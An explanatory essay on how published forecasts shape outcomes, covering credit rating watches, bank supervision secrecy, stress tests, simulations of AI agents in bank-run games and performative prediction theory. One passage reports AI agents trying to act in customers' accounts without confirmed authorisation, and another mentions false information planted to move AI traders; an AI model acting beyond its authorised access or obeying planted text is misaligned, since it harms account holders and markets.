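Some warnings do prevent the failure they predict, but it is hard to tell how many of the firms would have recovered anyway. Hirsch and Bannier (2008), in *The Economics of Rating Watchlists*, cite figures showing that about 65% of Moody's watches for a downgrade ended in one and about 25% ended with the old rating confirmed. Negative outlooks leave more time for repairs. Poon and Shen's *The roles of rating outlooks* covers 5,651 negative outlooks that S&P issued between 1981 and 2015. S&P confirmed the rating after 54% of them, and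 someone scoring its predictions would count that 54% as false alarms, although an unknown number helped prevent a downgrade.

A warning may have helped Microsoft avoid a downgrade. Moody's gave the company a negative outlook in 2016 and explained what would lead to a downgrade. About 16 months later, after Microsoft had improved on those points, Moody's confirmed the rating. Poon and Shen also describe a study of 309 credit watches. In 162 of them, the news of the confirmation mentioned improvements such as reducing financial risk or raising income.

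Poon and Shen found that firms whose ratings S&P confirmed after a negative outlook had improved their finances more than similar firms with no negative outlook. But S&P confirms a rating largely because the firm's finances look better, so this comparison selects firms that improved. A fairer test compares firms that S&P downgraded after a negative outlook with firms it downgraded without one. The finances of the warned firms had worsened, and the difference between the two groups was not significant.

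Share price reactions don't settle whether the implicit contract theory is right. Hirsch and Bannier found that shares reacted less to a downgrade that followed a watch than to a direct one, and read this as support for the theory. Poon and Shen also found a smaller fall after a watch (2.73%, compared with 3.25% for a direct downgrade), but they take the same theory to predict a larger fall, because a firm that fails to repair itself when given the chance reveals bad news. Both results could also arise because many investors had already sold when the agency announced the watch.

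Having a rating confirmed seems to benefit a firm. *Are credit rating agencies still relevant?* (Driss, Massoud and Roberts, 2019) found that firms whose ratings were confirmed after a rating watch then took on more long-term debt and invested more. If lenders treat the confirmation as evidence that a firm is sound, a warning can leave a sound firm better off than no warning would.

The best evidence that firms respond to warnings comes from the more precise ones that S&P has increasingly published since 2008. These give the financial ratios at which it would consider downgrading a firm, such as debt above four times yearly earnings (an invented figure). They are conditional forecasts of the agency's own behaviour, and they show managers what they have to change. An auditor's statement of "substantial doubt" gives managers much less guidance.

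Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, collected these thresholds from more than 20,000 S&P reports. Unusually many firms ended the year just on the safe side of their threshold, and unusually few just beyond it. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the real thresholds with averages for firms of the same rating and industry. Firms probably stayed just within the published thresholds on purpose, though some may have done so by delaying a purchase until after the accounts closed, which makes a firm little safer.

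Firms with less room before their threshold also borrowed less, and the safer ones cut dividends and share buybacks. Firms with less room still crossed their thresholds more often than others, presumably because S&P sets tighter limits for firms already in difficulty. About 32% of crossings led to a downgrade or a worse outlook within a year, compared with 18% of cases overall. S&P therefore has some discretion when a firm crosses a threshold, whereas a rating trigger in a loan contract takes effect at once.

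These studies measure debts, profits and ratings. None of them counts the defaults that a watch prevented.

### Prices when investors expect a rescue

Many economists have urged bank supervisors to use market prices as an early warning, since investors may notice trouble first. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that relying on this warning can stop it from appearing. If investors expect the supervisor to help a weak bank, they will pay more for its shares, and the price will not fall low enough to prompt that help.

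Suppose, with invented numbers, that help adds 20 to a bank's value but costs the supervisor enough that it wants to help only banks worth less than 50. Investors know what each bank is worth and what the supervisor will do.

| Bank's value without help (invented) | Does the supervisor help? | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Yes | 45 |
| 35 | Yes | 55 |
| 45 | Yes | 65 |
| 55 | No | 55 |
| 65 | No | 65 |
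| 75 | No | 75 |

A price of 65 could belong to a bank worth 45 that is about to receive help or to a bank worth 65 that doesn't need any. A supervisor who sees only the price must treat them alike. If it helps both, investors will bid the stronger bank's price up to 85. If it helps neither, the weaker bank's price will fall to 45. Either way, 65 is the wrong price for one of them, so no set of prices is consistent with what the supervisor will do. In a simple trading version of the model, dealers stop quoting prices for some banks because they would lose money at any price.

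The supervisor can solve this problem if it has its own estimate of the bank's value. In this example, two banks with the same price differ in value by at least 20, so an estimate that is always off by less than 10 can fit only one of them. If the price is 65 and the estimate is 50, give or take 8, the bank must be the one worth 45. If the estimate could be off by 15, an estimate of 55 would fit both banks. Market prices are therefore most useful to a supervisor that already inspects banks well, and they can't replace the inspections.

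A supervisor with fairly good information can still make mistakes. If the supervisor sometimes helps banks worth slightly more than 50, investors will pay more for those banks. Their prices then match those of banks worth slightly less than 50, so the supervisor has more trouble telling the two groups apart and keeps giving help by mistake. Bond and colleagues find that a supervisor who watches share prices can get stuck giving too much help in this way, while one who watches debt prices can get stuck giving too little.

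A supervisor can remove these mistaken outcomes by watching both shares and debt or by publishing its own estimate, but neither works if its information is poor. Promising in advance to act on the price alone does not achieve the supervisor's preferred policy either. Of the remedies considered, only a second market works however little the supervisor knows. It trades a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 if it doesn't. When the share price is 65, a contract price of 1 means the bank is worth 45 and needs help, while a contract price of 0 means it is worth 65. The two prices together separate the bank's condition from the expected response, but only if everyone can observe and verify the intervention.

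The problem arises only when intervention benefits investors who hold the securities whose prices the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor closes weak banks and sells their assets cheaply, investors who expect it to act push a low price even lower, which makes the signal clearer.

Real prices seem to include the expected response. *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (DeYoung, 2001) reports that bank examinations produce information that is not yet in market prices, and that investors price in the action it will probably lead to. Bond and colleagues note that, in the same research, the price of weaker banks' debt rose in response to an unexpectedly poor examination rating. Other studies they cite found only a weak link between a bank's risk and the price of its debt when government support was more likely. Steady debt prices may therefore mean either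 that a bank is sound or that investors expect a rescue.

### Private warnings to banks

Bank supervisors can warn a bank without telling its depositors, and there is reasonably good evidence that their attention changes outcomes. Federal and state supervisors examine many state-chartered American banks on a fixed rotation. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation to compare the two groups in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal supervisors were almost twice as likely as state supervisors to lower a bank's rating, and banks reported higher capital ratios under them. Because banks don't choose whose turn it is, the rotation comes close to assigning warnings by chance, which is hard to find among auditors. Failure rates were also higher where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, though states differ in other ways that could explain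 this.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when supervision suddenly weakened. In 1983 the office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and many of its staff left. Examinations became less frequent, and the savings banks took more risks and failed more often than comparable institutions elsewhere. But supervision includes orders and penalties as well as warnings, so neither study measures the effect of a private warning alone.

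American supervisors grade each bank from 1, the soundest, to 5, and the law forbids the bank to reveal its grade. Even a bank with a 1 must keep its grade secret, because if the best banks could publish theirs, depositors would assume that the others had a 2 or worse. Banks with a 2 would then want to publish too, followed by those with a 3, until depositors could identify the weakest banks by their silence.

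In 1932, newspapers printed partial lists of American banks that had secretly borrowed from a government emergency lender. Sriya Anbil's *Managing stigma during a financial crisis* (2018) found that the listed banks lost about 5% to 7% more of their deposits than banks that had also borrowed but were not listed. Both groups had needed help, so the publicity probably caused most of the difference.

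News of a rescue can also set off a bank run. On 13 September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Depositors queued outside its branches from the next day until the government guaranteed their money. In October 2008 the US Treasury avoided singling out any bank by putting $125 billion into nine large banks at once, including some that said they didn't need it.

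Secrecy also has drawbacks. Investors who can't identify risky banks can't charge them more for funding, which removes one reason for bankers to be careful. Outsiders can't see when a supervisor is too lenient, as IndyMac's was. Secrecy can also give people false reassurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation publishes the number and combined assets of banks graded 4 or 5, without naming them. At the end of March 2008, these banks had combined assets of about $26 billion. IndyMac alone had $32 billion, so anyone who compared the two figures could tell that it was not on the list, but it failed in July.

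### Publishing the results of a stress test

A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Since 2009 American supervisors have published the results for large banks by name, even though they keep their ordinary grades secret. The difference in 2009 was that the government had promised money to any bank that fell short.

In May 2009 the Federal Reserve announced that ten of the 19 largest American banking groups needed about $75 billion more capital between them, and told each one how much it needed. The Treasury had already promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise privately. Because of that promise, investors had little reason to flee a bank that did badly, and the banks had time to raise the money. Nearly all of the ten did so without the Treasury's help.

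European supervisors fared worse, publishing a reassuring forecast that investors soon stopped believing. In July 2010 they reported that only seven of 91 banks had failed their stress test, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. The large Irish banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Miguel Faria-e-Castro, Joseba Martinez and Thomas Philippon explain in *Runs versus Lemons* (2017) why a government's finances affect how much it can safely reveal about banks. If it reveals nothing, investors can't tell good banks from bad ones and may refuse to fund any of them. If it reveals a great deal, creditors may run on the banks that look weak. A government that can afford to protect those banks can risk a more revealing test, while one with little money has reason to publish a vaguer one. On this view, supervisors should decide how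 they will deal with weak banks before deciding how much to publish.

More openness can also reduce what supervisors learn, since banks may give examiners less access if they know the findings will become public, as Bond and colleagues point out. In *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, Bond and Goldstein (2015) find that a government may do better to limit its transparency and its reliance on market prices, because both can reduce the information those prices contain.

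### Rules on ratings and audit reports

Although lawmakers can't keep credit ratings secret, they can change how people must respond to them. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required US federal agencies to stop requiring reliance on credit ratings in their rules and to use other measures of creditworthiness instead. This should reduce forced selling after a downgrade, but it could also weaken the threat that makes a credit watch work. In the example of the safe and risky plans, if the share of lenders who follow ratings falls from 50% to 30%, the average repayment can rise to 117.5, and the owners may choose the risky plan. Many lenders still follow ratings, because state insurance regulators, investment funds and private loan contracts continue to use them.

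The European Union has focused on the timing of ratings. Under rules it adopted in 2013, after the euro-area crisis, rating agencies must publish a calendar each December of the dates when they will rate governments the following year. They can schedule at most three dates a year for a rating the government didn't request. Ratings come out on a Friday after European markets have closed, so investors and officials have a weekend to consider them. The agency must also tell the government at least a full working day in advance, so that it can point out factual errors. An agency can depart from the calendar if it explains why. The calendar keeps the timing from surprising investors, but they can still sell beforehand if they expect a downgrade.

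The effect of an auditor's warning depends heavily on what readers infer when a report contains none. Most countries outside the United States base their audit rules on international standards, including ISA 570, which covers going concern. Until now, ISA 570 has required a separate section on the firm's survival only when the auditor finds a "material uncertainty" about it. A revised version applies to accounts for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies will publish their first reports under it in early 2028.

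Under the revised standard, every audit report will have a section on going concern. Auditors who find no material uncertainty will say so there. They must also consider at least the twelve months after the managers approve the accounts, rather than after the date of the accounts. For a company that approves its December accounts in April, this extends the period by about four months. American auditors of listed companies follow the PCAOB's separate standard, so the change does not affect them.

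Auditors of listed companies will also have to say more about close calls, where managers needed significant judgement to conclude that there was no material uncertainty. The auditor must describe how it assessed that conclusion. This gives readers something between silence and a full warning, which could make the full warning less of a shock. But some lenders may treat a close call as a warning, as they may have done with the milder disclosures in Japan.

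## How do AI depositors and investors react to signs of distress?

A warning can ruin or save a firm only if people act on it, and some people now leave part of that to AI agents, which are programs that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent can read the news about a bank and move its owner's money. The response function f(p) therefore depends partly on how these agents react to a forecast, which may differ from how people would.

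Almost all the evidence comes from simulations. Some researchers study AI agents as investors themselves, while others use language models as a cheap substitute for human depositors. Even if a model imitates nervous customers well, its behavior in that role may be a poor predictor of what an AI agent would do with a customer's savings.

### A fund that investors can leave

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, had AI agents play a game about a mutual fund, which pools investors' money and lets them take it out early. Fifty investors hold one share each, and 30 of them are free to leave. An investor who leaves gets 1, but the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay it. An investor who stays gets

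2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where W is the number who leave and θ is the strength of the fund's fundamentals, from 0 to 1. Below a θ of 0.5, leaving is better whatever the others do, and above about 0.77 staying is better. In between, the choice depends on the others, as in a bank run. At 0.6, for example, staying pays more as long as fewer than 20 others leave.

The study compared two kinds of agent. The first used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error already common in algorithmic trading. For each level of fundamentals, the agent keeps a score for leaving and a score for staying. It usually picks the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Each of the 25 training runs lasted 500,000 episodes.

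The second kind was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which read the rules of the game and reasoned about them in writing before it chose. All 30 investors were separate copies of it with the same instructions, and the researchers ran three rounds. They also had another language model read the written reasoning and record what each investor assumed about the others.

| What investors face | Standard theory | Q-learning agents | Language models |
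|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows θ | Between 0.5 and 0.77, all leave or all stay | All leave below about 0.56, all stay above | Some leave and some stay between 0.5 and 0.77 |
| The fund may also default | No change | Most leave until θ is about 0.85 | Almost no change |
| Each has a slightly wrong estimate of θ | Each leaves if the estimate is below about 0.57 | Too many leave if the estimates are poor | Close to the theory |

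### Why the trial-and-error agents leave too often

Without default risk, the Q-learning agents behaved sensibly. They switched from leaving to staying at the point where staying becomes worthwhile for an agent who believes each of the others is equally likely to stay or leave.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The fund now earned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged, so investors who care only about averages should have behaved as before. But the Q-learning agents left in large numbers even when the fundamentals were strong enough that staying was the better choice regardless of what the others did.

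This happens because of how the agents learn. After each episode, an agent's new score for the action it took is nine-tenths of the old score plus one-tenth of the payoff. As an invented example using the paper's settings, suppose θ is 0.8, everybody stays, and an agent's score for staying has settled at its true average of 1.6. Each default cuts the score by a tenth, so five in a row would take it to 0.94, below the 1 that leaving always pays. The chance that any given five episodes all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but training is so long that some agents will have such a streak.

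An agent that has switched to leaving rarely learns what staying would have paid, so it has little information to correct its score for staying. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. When an agent leaves, it also makes staying less rewarding for the others.

Agents were more willing to stay when they had less to lose. When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, and the average return was unchanged, the θ at which agents began to stay fell by about 0.2. Slower learning only delayed their leaving. At a θ of 0.8, they first learned to stay but later drifted back towards leaving, so a tester who stopped early would have passed them. When the fund could also run out of money during a rush, agents left at even higher values of θ, up to about 0.95.

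It is unclear how far this applies to real trading systems. The agents would have recovered if they had kept experimenting, but Anand and colleagues consider that unrealistic because experiments cost money. A company that trains its agents on simulated markets could afford many more experiments. The result is most worrying for agents that learn from their own losses once deployed, because a few bad failures may teach them to pull out of every weak bank.

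### Language models that disagree

The language models handled default risk well. They compared average payoffs and nearly always calculated correctly how many others would have to leave before staying became the worse choice.

The AI investors had difficulty guessing what the others would do. At a θ of 0.55, some stayed because they reasoned that everyone would see the benefit of staying. Others left because they expected a rush to safety, gave each investor an even chance of leaving, or prepared for the worst. The models had identical instructions and ran on the setting with the least randomness, so tiny numerical differences in the computation were enough to lead them to different reasoning and decisions.

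A split like this is still costly. At 0.55, staying becomes the worse choice once 14 others leave. The game ends after one decision, so those who stayed could not leave later. Real investors who saw such an outflow could withdraw the next day, which might turn a partial run into a full one.

The models' reasoning was much more alike when each received its own estimate of θ, with an error of up to 0.05 in either direction. All 30 then assumed that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some cutoff, as in the global games described earlier. Their decisions still differed because their estimates did. In one round at a θ of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed. The theory predicts an average of 21 or 22 departures in that situation, so these investors were a little less inclined to leave than it implies, although chance errors in their estimates may explain some of the gap.

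Private information may not make AI investors predictable in practice. The instructions stated exactly how the errors were distributed, as a textbook problem would, and some of the models recognised the problem as a global game. An assistant that reads a worrying article about a bank won't be told what other assistants have read. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement without that information.

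The wording of the instructions also mattered. When the researchers removed every mention of funds and money and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer models chose the equivalent of leaving. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback has made language models cautious about money. That explanation fits poorly with their other result, because a cautious investor should also have left more often when the fund could default. Since the models responded differently to the same payoffs, two warnings that give the same probability in different words might also affect AI readers differently.

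Anand and colleagues checked their agents against equations but did not compare them with human players. The game also had no published forecasts, so the experiment shows how these agents respond to fundamentals but not how they would respond to a downgrade or an auditor's doubt.

### Language models standing in for people

Sophia Kazinnik, one of the paper's four authors, had used a language model to play bank depositors in 2023. She showed the simulated customers a viral post spreading panic about their bank, and she varied the messages the bank sent them. A bank could use this method to compare dozens of reassuring messages in an afternoon. It would still need to test the best ones on real customers, because a message that calms a language model may not calm a person who has seen a queue outside the bank.

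In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) let simulated depositors influence each other. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini played customers of three banks modelled on Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank. In each round, a depositor saw figures on the bank's condition, whether the deposit was insured, how many customers had withdrawn in the previous round, and what its contacts had posted. It then withdrew or stayed, and could write a post. The researchers used Twitter data from March 2023 to set how strongly a few popular accounts dominated the network and how easily alarm about one bank spread to another.

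The study tested 4,900 combinations of settings and random starting points, and also ran full simulations with the language model. More connections between a bank's depositors made runs more likely and faster, even with the same fundamentals. Failures also became much more common once the rate at which bad news spilled over from one bank to another reached about 0.10. Factors that had weak effects separately had a strong effect in combination, for example when two banks shared well-connected depositors.

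The simulation is more convincing about whether a tipping point exists than about exactly where it is. The spillover rate is a setting in the simulation, and it is unclear what a supervisor would measure to estimate it for a real bank. But if real networks have a tipping point, the same warning could be harmless for a long time and then disastrous after a small change in how people share news.

In the main simulation, 30% of deposits left the Silicon Valley Bank model, 40% left First Republic and 6% left the regional bank. The first two failed, as in real life. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scripted part of the stress at both banks. They also gave Silicon Valley Bank the highest initial perceived risk of default and set it to close once 25% of deposits had been withdrawn, compared with 35% for First Republic and 40% for the regional bank. They had chosen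 the regional bank as the safe one partly because talk about Silicon Valley Bank had hardly affected it on Twitter.

Rajan and Ruaño also report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured ones withdrew. An average of those two rates can't be as low as 30%, so the figures must measure different things. One possible reason is that the simulated banks can process only a limited number of withdrawals per round, which would let many customers try to withdraw before much money leaves.

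They argue that their simulation fits the real run better than a global-games model, which they say predicts that more than 99% of depositors would withdraw. But in their version of that model, depositors withdraw only if they estimate the bank's strength at below 0.251, and Silicon Valley Bank's strength is set at 0.93. With those numbers, almost nobody would withdraw, so the comparison can't show which approach is better.

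Unlike Anand and colleagues, they compared the language model's choices with people's. In a laboratory experiment, people had chosen between a high-paying but fragile bank and a safer one, then decided whether to withdraw early. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the language model chose the safer one more often, and it withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. People had shifted in the same directions, but their choices were more varied. Giving the model worked examples made its choices less like people's.

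This check covered only the first round of one experiment, before anybody had seen what the others did. The main result of the simulation depends on how depositors react to each other's posts and withdrawals over many rounds, which the check didn't test. The greater variety in human choices also matters, because a few people who panic for no good reason can start a run and a few who never withdraw can stop one. A model with too few of either may get the tipping point wrong.

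Both language models date from the spring of 2025 and are well behind the ones people use now. Newer models may reason better about what others will do. That could help them agree to stay, or agree to leave first.

### Could agents empty a bank in minutes?

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led its review of Silicon Valley Bank, spoke in Milan on 16 November 2026 on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. He warned that AI agents could detect a better interest rate or a sign of strain at a bank and move deposits at once, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of the speech, *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), describes runs that take only minutes.

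Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, had gone further in June. According to Banking Dive, he told regulators that Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds with AI agents, and that regulators were not prepared for it.

These are scenarios, and there is no known case of a bank run led by AI agents. Barr reported that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts without authorisation the bank could confirm, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). That is a problem of identity and fraud, and it is little evidence of whether agents would flee a troubled bank. US banks have responded by limiting agents' access, as International Business Times' *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (2026) reports.

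In survey results published on the Friday before Barr's speech, 87% of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its Financial Stability Report named AI as a notable risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their concerns included cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint, so the figure doesn't measure how many of them expect AI agents to cause bank runs.

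Much of the public argument has been about depositors moving cash to earn more interest, which is milder than a run. The investment firm Apollo suggested in *Is an Agentic Bank Run Coming?* that assistants such as Meta's Muse could soon move household cash from current accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A great deal of money could move. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026) cites a figure of about $1.6 trillion for deposits that earn no interest at JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo alone.

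Beliūnas (2026), in *The Agentic Bank Run is coming for banking’s cheapest money*, replies that most of this cash would stay within the banking system, and that agents will threaten banks' profits long before their deposits. This is probably right for banks as a group, but a single weak bank can still fail if its customers move their money to a stronger one. Having to pay more for deposits also reduces a bank's profits, which weakens its fundamentals.

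*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives technical obstacles and the inertia of most depositors as reasons why agents won't soon sweep everyone's deposits out of the banks. But agents might remove that inertia, which could make a previously safe bank vulnerable to runs.

In the invented bank from earlier, a depositor should leave only if at least 58 of the other 99 will. If 50 of the 100 depositors never move their money, at most 50 can leave, so waiting is always better. If 20 of those inactive depositors then hand their accounts to AI agents, up to 70 depositors' money can leave, and a run can fulfil itself even though the bank's assets are the same. Even well-designed agents that don't overreact make this possible, because they will move money when leaving is the better choice.

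Agents that manage company cash may matter more than household assistants, however. Rajan and Ruaño note that a small number of large depositors drove the runs of March 2023. Many large depositors are companies with balances far above the insurance limit. A family whose savings are fully insured has little to gain from withdrawing them, and a competent agent should take that into account. A company that lets an agent manage its cash has good reason to tell it to withdraw early.

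The 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank took little more than a day without AI agents, so the main added danger from agents is that regulators would lose the little time they still have. In 2023 they had a night to prepare to close the bank. If agents had made all the withdrawal requests within minutes, regulators would have needed to decide in advance how to respond, or to have a way to slow withdrawals.

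Some of those means already exist on a small scale. The brokerage Robinhood offers accounts for AI agents that keep the agent's money separate, limit what it can do and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An expert quoted in the article wants banks to route all agents through a single controlled point until regulators set rules. Barr asked for technical limits on agents and proof that the customer has consented to each action. Asking customers to confirm every large transfer would bring back some of the old delay, but it would also delay people who have good reason to withdraw their money.

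### Many agents, few models

Barr also worried that traders who use a small group of AI models with overlapping training data might react to news in the same way. A flaw in the models, or false information planted for them to read, could then move a whole market. He added that traders do not yet widely use generative AI to trade on its own, so this scenario is also hypothetical.

Depositors' AI agents are more dangerous to a bank when they share a model, because they can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 depositors has an agent with a 10% chance of misreading a harmless announcement as a sign of collapse. If the agents make mistakes independently, about 10 depositors withdraw their money, and the chance that 58 or more do so is practically zero. If the agents all use one model and always react alike, there is a 10% chance that all 100 depositors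 withdraw at once. The average number of mistaken withdrawals is 10 in both cases, but only the shared model puts the bank in danger. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this danger, because each agent has the same 10% error rate either way.

In the experiment with DeepSeek's model, however, copies of the model with identical instructions chose differently. They disagreed only when the fundamentals were in the middle range, where the right choice depends on what the others do. Every copy left when the fundamentals were clearly weak and stayed when they were clearly strong. If a false report made a sound bank look insolvent, all the copies would therefore leave, without having to guess what the others would do.

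Customers also give their assistants different instructions, and the assistants may read different sources. These differences would make the assistants' reactions less alike, while a single widely read forecast would make them more alike. To judge how much damage a forecast might do, its publisher would therefore need to know which models its readers use and how many of those readers act on it. Anand and colleagues want regulators to start collecting part of this information by requiring financial firms to report what types of AI they use and how they trained them.

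## Can a public forecast be correct when people react to it, and does retraining find it?

If people react gradually to a public forecast, at least one forecast is correct. If the reaction is also weak, a forecaster who keeps retraining on the results will find it. Rating triggers and bank runs can produce sudden, strong reactions. Retraining may then settle on the more harmful of two correct forecasts, or it may never settle if a warning brings a sudden rescue.

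In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Simon's paper on election polls both used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

For a single probability, a square graph shows why. The published forecast p runs along the bottom and the true risk f(p) runs up the side, both from 0% to 100%. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where f(p) = p. The curve of f(p) can't start below the diagonal, because no risk is below 0%, or end above it, because no risk is above 100%. If the curve has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

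If the curve has a jump, it can get from one side of the diagonal to the other without touching it. In the rescue version of the earlier loan example, the true risk is 60% after any forecast below 30% and 10% after any other forecast. The curve is above the diagonal for forecasts below 30% and below it for all others, so no forecast is correct.

However, a correct forecast always exists if every jump is upward, because an upward jump can't take the curve from above the diagonal to below it. Jumps are upward when a warning sets off a rating trigger or a run. For example, when lenders refuse to renew at a forecast of 30%, the risk jumps from 10% to 60%. The difficulty in these cases is that several forecasts can be correct.

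Even without such jumps, a correct forecast may not exist for a whole economy. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo points out that the 1954 proofs also don't show how to find a correct forecast. Someone who knew what outcome each possible forecast would lead to could pick out a correct one, but a real forecaster only knows what happened after the forecasts already published. The usual response is to retrain, which means fitting the model to the latest results, publishing its new forecasts and repeating.

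### Retraining on the loan example

Suppose a forecaster covers many firms like the one in the loan example, enough that the share that default equals the true risk. Each year, the forecaster publishes the previous year's default rate as its forecast. The table shows each published forecast and the default rate it leads to (all the numbers are invented).

| Year | Lenders may refuse, first forecast 25% | Lenders may refuse, first forecast 35% | Rescuers may step in, first forecast 25% |
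|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25%, then 10% default | 35%, then 60% default | 25%, then 60% default |
| 2 | 10%, then 10% default | 60%, then 60% default | 60%, then 10% default |
| 3 | 10%, then 10% default | 60%, then 60% default | 10%, then 60% default |
| 4 | 10%, then 10% default | 60%, then 60% default | 60%, then 10% default |

A first guess that is ten points higher leads to 50 more defaults per hundred firms every year. Both forecasters are exactly right from the second year onwards, so neither has reason to try a different number. In the rescue version, the forecast is always a year behind the default rate. A high forecast brings rescuers, so few firms default and the next forecast is low. Nobody then comes to the rescue, defaults rise, and the forecast keeps alternating between 60% and 10%.

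The first forecast still matters when reactions are gradual. In the example of the newspaper that forecasts a bank run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. If the newspaper retrains in the same way, any first forecast below 60% eventually leads to 10%, and any above 60% leads to 90%. A forecast of exactly 60% is correct but fragile, because a forecast one point away from 60% moves the true risk about 1.2 points away, and the next forecast is then further from 60%.

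### Stable and optimal models

A predictive model has adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on a dataset, where the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. In ordinary theory, the data come from the same source whichever model is in use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, replaced that fixed source with a map, D(θ), from each model to the data that people produce after reacting to it.

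The average loss of a model on the data it produces is its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a single case, such as a firm's accounts and whether it defaulted, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases we score them on.

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all models. To check for stability, we test every rival on the data that the current model produced, whereas to check for optimality, we test each rival on the data that its own use would have produced.

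The loan example shows how stable and optimal forecasts can differ. Suppose we score forecasts by their Brier loss, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a default and 0 otherwise). When lenders may refuse, 10% and 60% are both stable, with average losses of 0.09 and 0.24, so only 10% is optimal. In the rescue version, no forecast is stable, but 30% is optimal. It is the lowest forecast that brings in the rescuers, and its average loss is 0.13. A forecaster who published 30% and then retrained would see that only 10% of firms had defaulted and would move away from the optimal forecast.

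Stability and optimality don't measure whether the firms are better off. If refusing the loans made default 95% likely instead of 60%, a forecast of 95% would be both stable and optimal, because a near-certain default is easier to predict than a 10% risk.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A developer can deploy a model, collect the resulting data and see whether retraining changes the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm a model is optimal, the developer would have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would have produced. The usual tests of a deployed model therefore check for stability, which the 60% forecaster already has.

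### How weak must the reaction be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The "earth mover's distance" measures this movement as the average distance that the points in the old data would have to travel to match the new data.

The other two terms describe the loss, which we can picture as a bowl with the best model at its lowest point. Strong convexity, γ, is the bowl's minimum curvature, so a high γ means its sides rise steeply. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how quickly the bowl's slope changes as the data or the parameters change.

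If the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε. That changes the slope of the bowl-shaped loss curve by at most βε, which shifts its lowest point by at most βε/γ. If this ratio is below one, each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable one. Ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the original distance when the ratio is 0.5, but getting that close may take almost 700 rounds when it is 0.99.

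For a single published probability scored by Brier loss, β and γ are equal, so the condition is simply that a one-point change in the forecast must change the true risk by less than one point. The curve in the sketch is then flatter than the diagonal everywhere and can cross it only once. The newspaper's curve fails this condition because it is too steep around 60%.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is shaped like a tilted plane instead of a bowl, the best model is always at one extreme or the other. Even a tiny change in people's reaction can reverse the tilt, so retraining can switch between the extremes forever.

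A developer can make the loss function curve more steeply by adding a penalty for large parameters, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this may eliminate the meaningful solutions. With a heavy enough penalty, a model would give almost every firm the same forecast regardless of the data. The model would be stable but of little use to lenders choosing between firms.

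If the reaction is weak, it hardly matters whether a model is stable or optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model then lie close together, within a distance proportional to ε.

Reactions to rating triggers far exceed the theorem's limit. In the loan example, raising the forecast from 29.9% to 30% raises the true risk by 50 percentage points, 500 times the change in the forecast. This multiple grows without limit as the starting forecast approaches 30%, so no finite ε can describe the reaction. A bank run has a similar threshold if a slightly worse forecast convinces depositors that most others will withdraw their money.

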